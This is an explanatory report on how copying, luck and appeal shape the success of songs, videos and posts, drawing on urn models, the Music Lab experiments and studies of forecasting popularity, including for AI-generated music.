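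Chance continues to affect a song's share after the tenth choice. The last column of this table gives the standard deviation of that share across many runs in which the song competes with an equally appealing one and both start with one download.

| Weight on own taste (β) | Deviation at choice 10 still left at choice 10,000 | Spread in a song's share at 10,000 downloads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no copying) | 0.1% | 0.5 points |
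| 0.5 | 3% | 1.4 points |
| 0.1 | 50% | 15 points |
| 0 (Pólya urn) | 100% | 29 points |

Hisakado and Mori found that if fewer than half the voters copy, the spread shrinks at the same rate as it does for coin tosses, though from a higher level. If half or more copy, it shrinks more slowly.

As long as β is above 0, however, each song's share eventually approaches its appeal. Copying delays this result without changing it, as *Digital herders and phase transition in a voting model* (2011) also notes. A generator whose clip is 6.7% more appealing than a rival's will therefore average only 51.6% of the choices between them. In this model, small early accidents create lasting gaps, but a small difference in appeal does not produce a large difference in average success. That happens only if appeal multiplies popularity, as in the urn with a 10% advantage, or if everyone recognises and chooses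 the better work, as in Rosen's market.

Early luck matters most when people copy heavily and make few choices while a work is in circulation. A video that drops out of sight after 100 choices still has 32% of the deviation it had at choice 10, even if β is 0.5. A song that people keep choosing for years has time to recover from a bad start. If generators add many new clips to a platform and the audience does not grow to match, each clip will get fewer choices and luck will probably matter more.

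When people copy each other's choices, a product's success is hard to forecast before release but can become easier to forecast soon afterwards. Colbaugh and colleagues examined two equally appealing items under strong social influence. At the outset, an even split and domination by one item were both likely. If the two were still level a short time later, there was about a 90% chance that they would stay roughly level and about a 0.1% chance that one would come to dominate. A producer who can't tell before release which of two songs will win could still find out early enough to act.

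### When a lead becomes permanent

An early lead can become permanent if it raises a song's chance of being chosen by more than the size of the lead. This can happen when some people simply follow the majority. Suppose half of all listeners use their own taste, which favours song A over song B by 60% to 40%, and the other half pick whichever song is ahead. If A is ahead, it gets 30% of all choices from the first group and 50% from the second, for a total of 80%. If B is ahead, A gets only the 30%, so B stays ahead. *Collective Adoption of Max-Min Strategy in an Information Cascade Voting Experiment* (2012) explains that voting models of this kind can settle on the wrong option. In this example, if fewer than about 17% of listeners followed the majority, A would overtake B even after falling behind.

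Milder copying can make success more unequal. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* describes an urn in which each new choice follows the majority of three randomly drawn earlier ones. An item with 60% of past choices then has a 64.8% chance of being picked next, so its lead tends to grow. Eventually one item's share approaches 100%, and chance determines which one.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (W. Brian Arthur, 1989) describes a similar process in markets for technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them, a property called *increasing returns*. Suppose half of all newcomers prefer video app A by five points, half prefer app B by five points, and every existing user makes an app half a point better for everyone. Once A is more than ten users ahead, even newcomers who prefer B will join A, so B never gets another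 user. Arthur calls this *lock-in*. In this example, lock-in takes about 121 newcomers on average, and each app is equally likely to win.

An app that newcomers slightly prefer can still lose the market to its rival. If 11 of every 21 newcomers prefer app A to app B, the formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives B about a 26% chance of locking in the market. B's chance falls below 1% if each user adds only a tenth of a point to an app's appeal, because lock-in then requires a lead of more than 50 users. The more people gain from joining others, the sooner one app locks in the market and the more the outcome depends on luck.

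After lock-in, a small improvement to the losing product won't win the market back, because it has to outweigh the whole benefit of the winner's larger following. But lock-in requires that benefit to keep growing as more people adopt the product. Arthur (1983) points out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that two technologies can share a market if the gains from further adoption level off.

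Each additional listener probably adds less to a song's appeal as the song becomes more popular. Once all of a listener's friends know it, another million strangers add little, and the listener can easily play a rival song next. People also tire of songs. Lock-in is more plausible for a video platform, where each new user can bring more videos and viewers, and perhaps for an artist whose fans have spent years getting to know the work.

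## The Music Lab experiments: the same songs in parallel worlds

In the urn model and its relatives, a song's success depends on how heavily people copy one another. We can't measure this copying from sales figures, because we see only one run of history. Eight publishers turned down the first Harry Potter book. They may have misjudged what readers wanted, or the book may have got lucky. Salganik and Watts (2009) explain in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that to find out, someone would have to rerun history several times from the day of publication. If the book succeeded in some runs and flopped in others, chance must have played a part.

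In 2004 and 2005, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts used a website called Music Lab to test how the same 48 songs would fare in parallel worlds, which nobody can do with Harry Potter.

### One control group and eight worlds

The songs had to be new to everybody. Salganik and colleagues drew about 200 bands at random from the paying members of PureVolume, a site where bands posted their music. They dropped any band that had toured widely or had 30,000 or more hits on its page. Of the bands they contacted, 51 agreed to take part. The experiment used 48 songs, the most that would fit legibly on a screen. A student-radio DJ and the music editor of Bolt, a website for teenagers, recognized none of the bands.

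Over two experiments, 14,341 people visited Music Lab, most of them from Bolt. A visitor saw a menu of band names and song titles, clicked on one, and rated the song from one to five stars while it played. The visitor could then download it for free or go back to the menu without it. A song's success was its share of all downloads.

The site assigned visitors at random. A fifth went to an independent group, whose menu showed only band names and song titles. A tenth went to each of eight "worlds", where the menu also showed how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero, and visitors didn't know that other worlds existed. Each experiment had about 1,400 people in the independent group and 700 in each world.

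A song's share of the independent group's downloads measures its appeal. All eight worlds started out alike, so any difference in a song's success between them came from who happened to arrive, in what order, and how later visitors reacted.

The two experiments differed in how they arranged the songs. In experiment 1, with 7,149 people, the songs appeared in a three-column grid, in a new random order for each visitor. In experiment 2, with 7,192 people, the songs in the eight worlds appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. The independent group in experiment 2 also saw a single column, but in random order.

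### How far apart the worlds ended up

To measure unpredictability, Salganik and colleagues compared a song's share of downloads in every pair of worlds and averaged the gaps:

uᵢ = Σ |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ| ÷ 28

Here mᵢⱼ is song i's share in world j, mᵢₖ is its share in world k, and the sum runs over all 28 pairs of the eight worlds. U, the figure for a whole experiment, is the average of u over the 48 songs. It would be zero if each song's share were the same in every world.

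Even without copying, two groups of 700 people will not download exactly the same songs, so U needs a baseline. Salganik and colleagues randomly split the independent group into two halves, each about the size of a world, and measured the gap between them. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the gaps.

"This Upcoming Winter" by the band Ember Sky shows what the measure picks up. It is the first song listed in *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets* (Salganik, 2008), so it was not hand-picked. In the eight worlds of experiment 1, it got 15, 10, 18, 40, 14, 25, 37 and 28 downloads, an average of 23. The independent group, which was twice as large as each world, downloaded it 44 times, or about 22 times for a group the size of one world. Copying left the song's average success almost unchanged, but the song got four times as many downloads in its best world as in its worst.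 If visitors had ignored each other, it would have got between 14 and 33 downloads in about 95% of worlds.

The average gap between two worlds was 13 downloads, or about 1.6% of a typical world's total. That makes this song roughly twice as unpredictable as the average song in experiment 1.

The table gives the main results. The listening and Gini figures come from Salganik and Watts. The unpredictability figures, which are in percentage points of market share, come from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, a reanalysis by Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012).

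| | Experiment 1 (random grid) | Experiment 2 (ranked list) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a visitor played the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance that a visitor played a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient, independent group | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Unpredictability, independent group | 0.5 | 0.4 |
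| Unpredictability, eight worlds | 0.8 | 1.27 |

All sixteen worlds were more unequal than the independent group in the same experiment, and every world in experiment 2 was more unequal than any in experiment 1. Unpredictability was also higher with visible counts than without them. An average song had 2.1% of the downloads, so the 1.27-point gap in experiment 2 means a song's share typically differed between worlds by about 60% of the average share.

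The evidence that a stronger signal makes success less predictable is weaker than the 2006 paper's summary suggests. Unpredictability rose by about half from experiment 1 to experiment 2, but Salganik and Watts put the chance of so large a difference arising by accident at about 6%, just above the usual limit of 5%. The share of visitors who were women or girls also rose, from 36% to 74%, because the researchers had advertised on different parts of Bolt.

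### What appeal bought

Salganik and colleagues found that a song's appeal still mattered. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik's favourite example, in the *zero variable cost* section of *Bit by Bit*, is "Lockdown" by the band 52Metro, which came first of the 48 songs in one world and 40th in another.

Measured by market share, the most appealing songs were the least predictable. A weak song had a small share in every world and seldom gained much, while a strong song might take a large share or end up near the average. Measured by rank, the songs in the middle moved around most. Salganik and Watts conclude that failure is easier to predict than success. This is a problem for anyone trying to build a system that produces hits, because it would have to work with the songs whose market share varies most.

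When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's success over the eight worlds, the average followed appeal closely. Among the best songs, it rose faster than appeal, especially in experiment 2. That pattern is closer to the urn in which appeal multiplies popularity than to Colbaugh and colleagues' model, where a song's average share approaches its appeal. It is also better news for the builder, because a producer who could improve songs that were already good would, on average, increase their success by more than their appeal.

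Salganik and Watts also asked how much an executive would gain from perfect audience testing. They added up the gaps between forecast and actual market shares over all 48 songs, so a perfect forecast would score 0 and the worst possible would score 2. In experiment 2, an executive who knew nothing and gave each song an equal share would score 0.77. One who used each song's exact share in the independent group would score 0.65, which is only 16% better.

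That figure probably understates how well appeal predicts success. The forecast assumes that a song's success will equal its appeal, but the ranked list widened the gaps between songs. A forecaster who widened the predicted gaps to match should do better. Part of the remaining error is sampling noise, since even two halves of the independent group differed by about 0.2 on this scale. Much of the error would remain after both corrections, because one forecast per song cannot match eight worlds with different results.

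### An older audience

Teenagers may copy more than adults, so Salganik and Watts repeated experiment 2 in the spring of 2005 with 2,930 people, most of whom they reached by emailing participants in an unrelated study. In this third experiment, 63% were 25 or older, compared with 10% in experiment 2. The group also had a higher proportion of men and of people from outside the United States. They played twice as many songs and liked them less.

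These participants still followed the download counts. Success was again more unequal and less predictable in the worlds with visible downloads than in the independent group. Inequality was similar to that in experiment 2, but unpredictability seems to have been lower. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because each person in these worlds played 7.2 songs on average instead of 3.5, so fewer good songs went unnoticed. Knowing a song's appeal cut the forecasting error by 38%, more than twice as much as with the younger audience.

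Different songs won with the older audience. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by a singer called Dante, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds in experiment 2, but the older audience put it fifth in one world and sixth in the other. Success with one audience was almost useless for forecasting success with the other. Compared with guessing that every song would get an equal share, it cut the error by 2% in one direction and raised it by 3% in the other. A generator trained on one group's reactions might therefore learn little about what another group will make popular, though the researchers call the comparison between audiences only suggestive.

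The repeat had only two worlds with counts, so there is one pair to compare. It also used the same songs, website and research team, so it mainly tests whether the result depends on the audience.

### Choosing to play and choosing to keep

A visitor first decided whether to play a song and then whether to download it. Krumme and colleagues concluded that other people's choices affected only the first decision.

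In the model by Krumme and colleagues, the probability that a visitor plays a song depends on how appealing its title is, its place on the screen and its current download count. The visitor then downloads the song with a probability that is fixed for each song, whatever its download count. When they simulated experiment 2 this way, they got an average Gini coefficient of 0.52, compared with 0.51 in the real worlds, and an unpredictability of 1.2 points, compared with 1.27. The model does not assume that visitors like a song better because others liked it.

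Their more direct evidence is weaker. They found that how well a title attracted plays was unrelated to the share of listeners who then downloaded the song, with an R² of 0.012. But this result comes from the independent group, which saw no counts, so it cannot show how counts affect downloading. Salganik's totals allow a more useful comparison, between download rates with and without counts. In experiment 1, 30.2% of plays led to a download in the eight worlds and 29.3% in the independent group. In experiment 2, the figures were 40.1% and 38.8%. With the older audience, they were 19.3% and 14.3%, a much larger gap. Those listeners may have treated the counts as a recommendation, or the counts may have led them to better songs, which they would have downloaded anyway.

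"This Upcoming Winter" fits the account by Krumme and colleagues. The number of people who played it ranged from 48 to 124 across the eight worlds, far more variation than chance would produce among groups of that size. The share of those listeners who downloaded it ranged from 21% to 40%, but with so few listeners, chance would produce a spread like that about one time in six.

If other people's choices mainly affect which songs get played, then how listeners respond after pressing play is the stable part of success and the part a reward model can learn. Luck affects how many people press play. Appeal is also harder to interpret because visitors to Music Lab chose songs by their titles. A song's share of downloads in the independent group therefore reflects both how inviting its title was and how much people liked the music, which were unrelated. A model trained on downloads would be rewarded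 for writing inviting titles as well as for composing music people like.

Krumme and colleagues also ran their model of experiment 2 for 100,000 plays instead of 2,500. Downloads per hundred plays rose from about 39 to 51 as visitors found the better songs, and the Gini coefficient rose to 0.69. Unpredictability fell only to about 0.8 points, whereas it fell almost to zero without visible counts. In the model, a longer run gives people better songs without making the winner predictable. This result depends on listing songs by downloads. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) finds that ranking them by quality makes such a market predictable.

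### AI-generated animals and AI listeners

In *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021) applied the Music Lab design to AI-made works. They used "ganimals", pictures of hybrid animals that an image generator made by blending species. Visitors to their site, Meet the Ganimals, voted for the animals they liked. In eight of the site's sixteen worlds, visitors saw each animal's vote count, and popular animals appeared larger. Four of these worlds and four of the other eight showed the animals in a list. The rest used a cloud of pictures that visitors could see all at once.

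Visible votes again made success more unequal, raising the Gini coefficient from about 0.62 to about 0.70. They also raised unpredictability from about 1.6 points to 2.6. Both effects appeared in the list and cloud layouts taken together, so a ranked list is not the only layout that produces them.

Epstein and colleagues had planned for at least 1,000 people, but the pandemic drew media attention elsewhere and only 549 voted, or about 34 per world. They analyzed inequality as they had preregistered but changed their measure of unpredictability. The design also differed from Music Lab's. Visitors could add new animals, so a given animal faced different rivals in different worlds. Even the lists without vote counts showed the most popular animals first, which should have made the effect of visible votes harder to detect.

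Epstein and colleagues found more variety of form where people could see the votes. Some worlds with visible votes drifted towards eyeless underwater creatures, while those without them mostly settled on animals with dog-like faces. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026) found the opposite effect on variety. In that experiment, 1,008 people took turns choosing a small black-and-white image from a set of twelve, altering it and adding their version to the set. They made less varied images when they could see how often earlier participants had picked each one. The two studies measured variety differently, and neither settles whether visible popularity increases or reduces it, but both found that visible popularity concentrates attention on fewer works.

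A company might hope to save money by rerunning Music Lab with AI listeners instead of people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 language models and 48 songs from the music generator Suno. Each simulated listener picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Most of the models copied more than people had. Among models that do not reason step by step before answering, unpredictability was more than twice the human level. For three of the reasoning models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was slightly below the human level when songs were listed by popularity. Stronger models generally copied less, so newer ones may copy about as much as people do, or even less. The comparison with people is loose, because the AI listeners never heard any music.

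### Stronger or weaker outside the laboratory?

Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising, critics and the media push people towards the same works. Music Lab visitors could take part only once and couldn't share opinions. They also had only 48 songs to choose from, and the researchers predicted that offering more songs would increase inequality and unpredictability.

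Some evidence supports the point about the menu. Epstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Antenore and others that used ten songs in a supervised computer room and found no effect of social influence. With only ten songs, people could try them all and didn't need other listeners' choices to guide them. The older Music Lab audience played more songs, and its market was also more predictable. Luck seems to matter most when each person samples a small part of what is available. On a platform that AI tools have filled with new songs, each person would sample only a tiny part.

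Salganik and colleagues also predicted that if the songs were closer in quality, success would be less unequal but harder to predict. Neither they nor the later studies tested this, but it bears on AI because companies that train generators on similar data might well end up with songs of similar appeal. Small accidents would then have more influence on which songs succeeded.

Advertising is a less convincing reason to expect luck to matter more. A publisher that spends most of its budget on the books it believes in makes those books more likely to succeed, so even very strong influence of this kind could make success more predictable, at least for the publisher. Music Lab's counts were accurate and nobody manipulated them, except in a later fourth experiment in which the researchers inverted the rankings.

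The ranked list in experiment 2 raises a further doubt about how much people copied each other, because a popular song had both a high count and a place near the top. Hashemi and colleagues found that people in the human independent groups strongly favoured certain positions even though the order was random. Some of what looks like copying in experiment 2 may therefore be a reluctance to scroll. This hardly matters to a song's owner, because a real chart also combines count and position. But experiment 1 is the better guide to how people use information about others' choices, and its effect was modest. The worlds differed by 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 points between two halves of the independent group.

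The worlds were also short-lived, each ending after about 700 visitors and roughly 1,000 downloads. Salganik and colleagues thought that more visitors would have changed little, since inequality and unpredictability had levelled off. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the song rankings in each half with the independent group's ranking. The later half matched better in 15 of the 16 worlds. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, the average match rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in experiment 1 and from 0.58 to 0.66 in experiment 2. Listeners were slowly correcting the effects of early chance, and did so more slowly in experiment 2, where songs were listed in order of popularity.

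## How much of success can be predicted before release

Music Lab ran the same market several times, but a song in a real market gets only one run. Martin and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the forecasting error in real markets is avoidable.

### The ceiling on R²

In their model of skill and luck, "skill" covers every stable fact that affects success and that someone could know before release, including who is releasing the work as well as its appeal. The differences in audience that remain among works of equal skill are luck, so the highest possible R² is:

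R² = 1 − (variation among works of equal skill ÷ variation among all works)

Suppose three weak songs get 0, 10 and 20 thousand plays, and three strong ones get 10, 40 and 100 thousand. A forecaster who knows exactly which songs are strong does best by predicting each group's average, 10 thousand for the weak songs and 50 thousand for the strong ones. Counting in thousands, the squared errors total 200 for the weak songs and 4,200 for the strong ones. The squared distances from the overall average of 30 total 6,800. The ceiling on the share of variation in plays that this forecaster can explain is therefore 1 − 4,400 ÷ 6,800, or about 0.35.

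More than half of the unavoidable error comes from one song, the hit with 100,000 plays. The forecaster's knowledge is still useful, because a producer who releases only strong songs will average 50,000 plays instead of 30,000. But the forecaster cannot tell which strong song will get 100,000 plays and which will get 10,000.

A model could score perfectly on these six songs by memorizing their totals, but that would not help it predict the next six. Forecasters therefore have to test a model on works it was not trained on.

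### What Twitter data showed in 2015

Martin and colleagues looked for the limit on how accurately success can be predicted. They collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to any of 100 popular English-language websites, and tried to predict how many retweets each would get. They trained their models on the first three weeks of tweets and tested them on the last week. Fewer than 3% of the tweets were retweeted by ten or more users.

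Features of the content, such as the website, subject and time of posting, explained almost none of the variation in retweets. Adding the same link's past retweets still left R² well below 0.05. Basic facts about the account, such as its age and number of followers, gave an R² of nearly 0.2. Adding the account's past success, measured as the average retweets of its last 200 tweets, raised R² to 0.42. R² reached 0.48 on the 183 million tweets for which every feature was available. Past success alone predicted retweets almost as well as all the features together.

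An account's record is known before it tweets, so it can help forecast how far a tweet will spread, but it is little help in deciding what to tweet. Katy Perry's account was the most followed in the data, with 76 million followers, so anyone could have predicted that her next tweet would spread further than a stranger's, whatever it linked to.

Such differences between accounts also make content look less important than it is. If one account has a million times as many followers as another, a link that doubles retweets will hardly affect R² across all tweets, though it matters a lot to the person posting it. The study does not report how well content predicts success within a single account.

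Martin and colleagues describe an earlier Twitter study by Bakshy and colleagues that reached an R² of about 0.34. Among tweets with the same forecast, the average number of retweets closely matched the prediction, but individual tweets got far more or far fewer.

### The ceiling in a simulated network

The Twitter results do not show how much of the unexplained half was luck. To find out how well success could be predicted with perfect knowledge, Martin and colleagues simulated a network of 7 million users in which, as on Twitter, a few had very many followers. A user who shared a post passed it to each follower with a fixed probability. They represented a post's appeal by its *reproduction number*, R₀, the average number of new people who share it for each person who already has. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each pairing of one of 10,000 starting accounts with one of 800 values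 of R₀, or 8 billion runs in total.

When every post had the same appeal, a forecaster who knew that appeal and the starting account could reach an R² of about 0.93 at the values of R₀ that best matched Twitter. Since the posts were equally appealing, the forecaster could tell which would spread further only from who posted them.

The highest possible R² fell steeply to 0.60 once posts varied in appeal, even though the forecaster still knew each post's exact appeal. R₀ averaged 0.20 with a standard deviation of 15% of that, so most posts were between 0.14 and 0.26.

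Martin and colleagues suggest that this happens because more contagious posts have larger and more variable audiences. The same effect appears in a simpler model in which everyone has similar numbers of followers and each sharer brings in a random number of others, with an average of R₀. The average audience is then 1 ÷ (1 − R₀), and its standard deviation is the square root of R₀ ÷ (1 − R₀)³. Raising R₀ from 0.2 to 0.8 makes the average audience 4 times as large but the standard deviation 16 times as large, so a producer who makes more contagious work gets a larger audience on average, but its size is much harder to predict. Similarly, the most appealing songs in Music Lab varied most in market share.

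Small mistakes in judging appeal also make success harder to predict. In another set of simulations, the forecaster had only a rough estimate of R₀, whose true value was 0.3. The highest possible R² was about 0.8 with a typical error of 20% and below 0.6 with a typical error of 30%. These simulations again gave every post the same true appeal, and Martin and colleagues note that real differences in appeal would lower the figures further.

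The exact numbers depend on a very simple model, in which users never see how many others have shared a post and the network is less clustered than real social networks. Martin and colleagues also point out that a different task, such as predicting which posts will be most popular, might have a different limit.

### Which forecasts say what to make

Forecasts improve greatly once a work has an audience. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SMTPD*, followed about 282,000 new YouTube videos daily for 30 days. Their model used the cover image, the text, the uploader's follower count and the video's popularity on its first day. They concluded that first-day popularity was crucial, and that the main difficulty in forecasting a video's success is predicting its initial popularity.

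The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a study by Shulman and colleagues of music, photos, books and tweets on four platforms. How fast an item spread at first almost entirely determined how predictable its later popularity was, and other features added little. *AutoCas* (2025) adapts language models to forecast retweets, but it also needs data from the start of each post's spread.

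Early signals can help a producer choose which finished works to promote, but a developer training a generator needs to score songs that nobody has heard yet. A model that depends on first-day plays cannot do this, and it may have learned nothing about music.

Even a forecast made before release can help a producer decide what to make only if it is based on something the producer can change. A record company can use a forecast based on a singer's fame to decide whom to sign. A forecast based on the melody or the opening seconds of a video could guide the work itself, and a developer could use it as a reward model.

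### The hit-song predictor that failed

The 2023 claim of 97% accuracy in predicting hit songs seemed to offer this kind of forecast before release. It was based on 33 people's reactions to 24 songs. The researchers used heart sensors to estimate listeners' brain responses, then averaged the results into three numbers per song. To get more data, they generated 10,000 artificial examples from the 24 real ones, more than 400 per song. They divided the examples into a training set and a test set only after generating the artificial ones.

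The test set was therefore full of near-copies of the training examples. When researchers at Princeton corrected the error, the model did little better than guessing. They also found that a model could reach 100% accuracy on the artificial data, so the original 97% meant little. The study gave no good evidence that listeners' bodily reactions are useful for forecasting, although a corrected result based on only 24 songs does not prove that they are useless.

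Even a genuine 97% accuracy would be less useful than it sounds, because hits are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 songs become hits, and a predictor is right about 97% of the hits and 97% of the others. It will pick 97 hits and 2,997 non-hits, so only about 3% of its picks will be hits. That is 31 times better than choosing at random, but a record company that backed every pick would still back mostly failures. Martin and colleagues warn that many studies hide this problem by testing on samples with similar numbers of successes and failures.

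### What newer models can predict from content

Models have improved greatly since 2015 and now predict well how people respond to an item once they see it. Jung and An's headline model, trained on clicks, used only text, and its size mattered little. A version with 0.6 billion parameters was right 83.2% of the time, and going from 4 billion to 8 billion parameters made no detectable difference.

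Extra reasoning did not make up for the lack of click data. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 73.7% of a sample of 600 pairs when it reasoned at length and voted five times on each. Pairs with similar click rates were harder for all the models. The small trained model got 87.1% right when the gap was large and 79.8% when it was small.

Video is also becoming more predictable. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement Prediction of Short Videos with Large Multimodal Models*, trained models on about 106,000 Snapchat videos to predict the share of viewers who would watch for more than five seconds. The models received the opening frames, title and description, and one also received the sound. None used the creator's record or early viewing data. On new videos, the best single model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.70 with the real figures, accounting for about half of the variation. A similar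 model without sound reached 0.66.

That is far better than Jung and An's near-chance results for watch time, though they used captions and compared pairs of videos shown to the same user. The Snapchat measure averages over more than 2,000 viewers per video, so, like a click-through rate, it roughly measures a video's appeal rather than how many people will see it.

Models do much worse at predicting audience size from content. In *APEX*, Husain and Herremans (2026) trained a model on the audio of about 211,000 songs made with the AI music generators Suno and Udio, and tested it on about 25,000 others. Most of these songs have no famous artist or record label behind them. The model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.35 with a score based on each song's streams, and 0.41 with a similar score for likes. Squaring these gives an R² of about 0.12 for streams and 0.17 for likes.

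Even these figures may overstate how well the model finds hits. They are based on each song's rank, so a song with a million streams counts as barely more successful than one with a hundred thousand if both are near the top. The same model predicted ratings of musical qualities such as coherence and naturalness much better, with correlations of up to 0.75. But those ratings came from another AI model, so the result shows only that one model can predict another's ratings.

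*Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals* (Somvanshi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that predicts which Reddit posts will go viral, defined as reaching roughly the top tenth for their community. The model used each post's text, timing and community, plus the topics that had recently drawn readers to Wikipedia, but not the author's track record. It identified 53% of the viral posts, and 31.9% of the posts it picked were viral, about three times the rate for random picks.

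A stricter setting made the model's picks more reliable, but it missed almost all the viral posts. It picked 434 posts, of which 307 (71%) were viral, while the test contained 11,459 viral posts. Reaching the top tenth is also much easier than becoming a hit. Somvanshi and colleagues divided the posts at random rather than by date, so the model trained on posts from the same period as those in the test, which a real forecaster cannot do.

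### What the creator's record adds

Studies that include facts about the account usually find that these improve predictions more than the content does. In *Modeling Engagement with Brand and Organizational TikTok Videos Using Machine-Assisted Theory-Ensemble Annotation*, Paekivi and Karjus (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to code 77 features, from camera angle to type of story, in each of 9,654 videos from 30 Estonian accounts. When they tested their predictions on accounts left out of the training data, adding these features to follower count and video age raised R² by only 0.056 to 0.078, depending on whether the outcome was likes, comments, shares or saves.

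Some of the weakness comes from Gemini's coding, which matched the majority of human coders 68% of the time and often found dramatic conflict in videos where people saw none. A model that learned directly from the videos, as Sun and colleagues' models did, might extract more information. But *The Single-File Test* (2026), a small study of posts on X, found that the state of the account before posting predicted reach better than the technical quality of the work.

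On the sharing site Freesound, how often music is downloaded and how highly listeners rate it are best predicted from different information. In *Predicting Audio Popularity*, El Hadi, Elbari and colleagues (2026) tested models that sorted music into low, medium and high numbers of downloads, scoring them on a scale where 1 is perfect. Models using tags, descriptions, the age of the file and the uploader's activity scored 0.74, while those using measurements of the sound itself scored 0.66. For listeners' average ratings, the models using the sound did better, scoring 0.64 against 0.51.

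This fits the Music Lab evidence that what gets people to press play differs from what they think of the music afterwards. However, the non-audio information included listeners' comments and ratings, which do not exist when a file first appears, so this is not a clean test of forecasting before release.

Information about the audience can matter as much as information about the creator. Jung and An also tested whether models could predict which of several news articles a particular reader would click. Their trained model was right 28.9% of the time from the headlines alone and 38.2% when it also had the reader's past clicks, compared with 21.8% for guessing. Claude Sonnet, without training on clicks, did about as well with the same history. A platform can use past clicks to show each person a more suitable article, but they do not show which article will become popular with everyone.

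### Does better judgment raise the ceiling?

The content features in the 2015 study were crude. They recorded a link's website and subject, but no model analyzed the article or video itself. Jung and An's results suggest how much crude features can miss. A simple classifier based on the words in each headline picked the winner 69.4% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the language model trained on clicks. A new study of Twitter with today's models would probably find that content explains more than 5% of success.

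This weakens one of Martin and colleagues' arguments. A single crude feature did almost as well as all their features together, which they took as a sign that most of the remaining variation was luck. But all the features might have missed how good each article was. The retweets that a link had received earlier should have captured some of that quality, yet they hardly helped. However, those retweet counts also depended on who had posted the link before, and many new links had no history.

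Some of the variation that looked like luck in 2015 may therefore have been appeal that nobody could measure. But better measurement cannot raise the ceiling, which already assumes perfect judgment. In the example of the six songs, suppose an AI judge sorts songs into weak and strong and is right 75% of the time. In a large market with the same mix of songs, its best forecasts would have an R² of about 0.09. A judge that was right 90% of the time would reach 0.23, and one that was always right would reach 0.35. That is the ceiling because the remaining differences in success are between equally good songs.

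| Judge's accuracy | R² | Average plays of songs judged strong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 | 30,000 |
| 75% | 0.09 | 40,000 |
| 90% | 0.23 | 46,000 |
| 100% | 0.35 | 50,000 |

As a judge of appeal becomes more accurate, the producer's average audience improves sooner than the forecasts do. A judge that is right 75% of the time achieves half of the possible gain in average plays but only a quarter of the possible R². A company can therefore profit from a model of appeal that is poor at forecasting individual successes. A model also doesn't need to be very accurate to outperform people. *The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing* (2025) reports that in earlier studies, human guesses about which posts would be popular were barely better than chance.

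Nobody knows the limit on how accurately the success of real songs and videos can be predicted. Husain and Herremans tried 24 versions of their model, and all had nearly the same accuracy, which might mean they were close to the limit. But every version used the same fairly small model to process the audio, so a better one might still find something they all missed. Only reruns like Music Lab's could measure the limit directly.

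How well success can be predicted may change if the market changes, for example if people copy each other less or works become more alike. In Martin and colleagues' simulations, the success of posts was easier to predict when the posts were more similar, whereas Salganik and colleagues expected more similar songs to be harder to predict. The two views are compatible, because the simulated posts came from accounts with very different followings, while every band in Music Lab was unknown. If several producers had equally good songs, the one with the largest following would be the most likely to succeed, but if they were all unknown, the winner would depend mostly on luck.

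## Making many attempts and backing the ones that take off

A company that cannot predict which songs will be hits can still count on having some if it releases enough songs, as in the earlier example of 10,000 songs a year. Even if each song has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a hit, a company that releases 90,000 songs a year will average nine hits a year and have none in only about one year in 8,000.

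This works only at a large scale. A band that records 12 songs a year at the same odds has about a 0.1% chance of a hit each year. A producer needs about 30,000 songs for a 95% chance of at least one hit.

Releasing more songs also matters more than improving them slightly. If training raised each song's chance of becoming a hit by 6.7%, the size of AdLlama's gain in clicks, the average number of hits would rise from 9 to 9.6. The company could get the same increase by releasing 6,000 more songs.

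### Why a large catalogue can still have bad years

The calculation assumes that songs succeed or fail independently. Songs from one generator may sound alike, so a change in taste can affect all of them at once. Suppose each song has a 1.8 in 10,000 chance of becoming a hit in the half of years when their sound is in fashion, and a 0.2 in 10,000 chance in the other half. The company still averages nine hits a year, but it averages about 16 in good years and 2 in bad ones. It gets no hits in about 8% of years.

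Releasing every song through one account adds another shared risk, because the platform could remove the account and all its songs with it. But an account's past success was the best predictor of retweets in Martin and colleagues' Twitter data, so one hit may help the account's other songs. A producer who spreads songs over many accounts gives up that help in return for a steadier number of hits.

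Even a steady number of hits does not guarantee a steady income, because a few hits earn far more than the rest. A common model of such heavy-tailed incomes gives the chance that a song earns more than x as:

P(income > x) = (m ÷ x)^α

Here m is the smallest income a song can have, and α is the *tail exponent*. If α is 2, songs that earn ten times as much are 100 times rarer. If α is 1.1, they are only about 13 times rarer, so enormous hits are much more common. The table applies the formula to a company that releases 90,000 songs a year.

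| | α = 2 | α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run share of income from the top 1% of songs | 10% | 66% |
| Top song's income in a typical year, relative to the catalogue's average yearly income | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| The same figure in the luckiest year in 20 | 0.7% or more | 48% or more |

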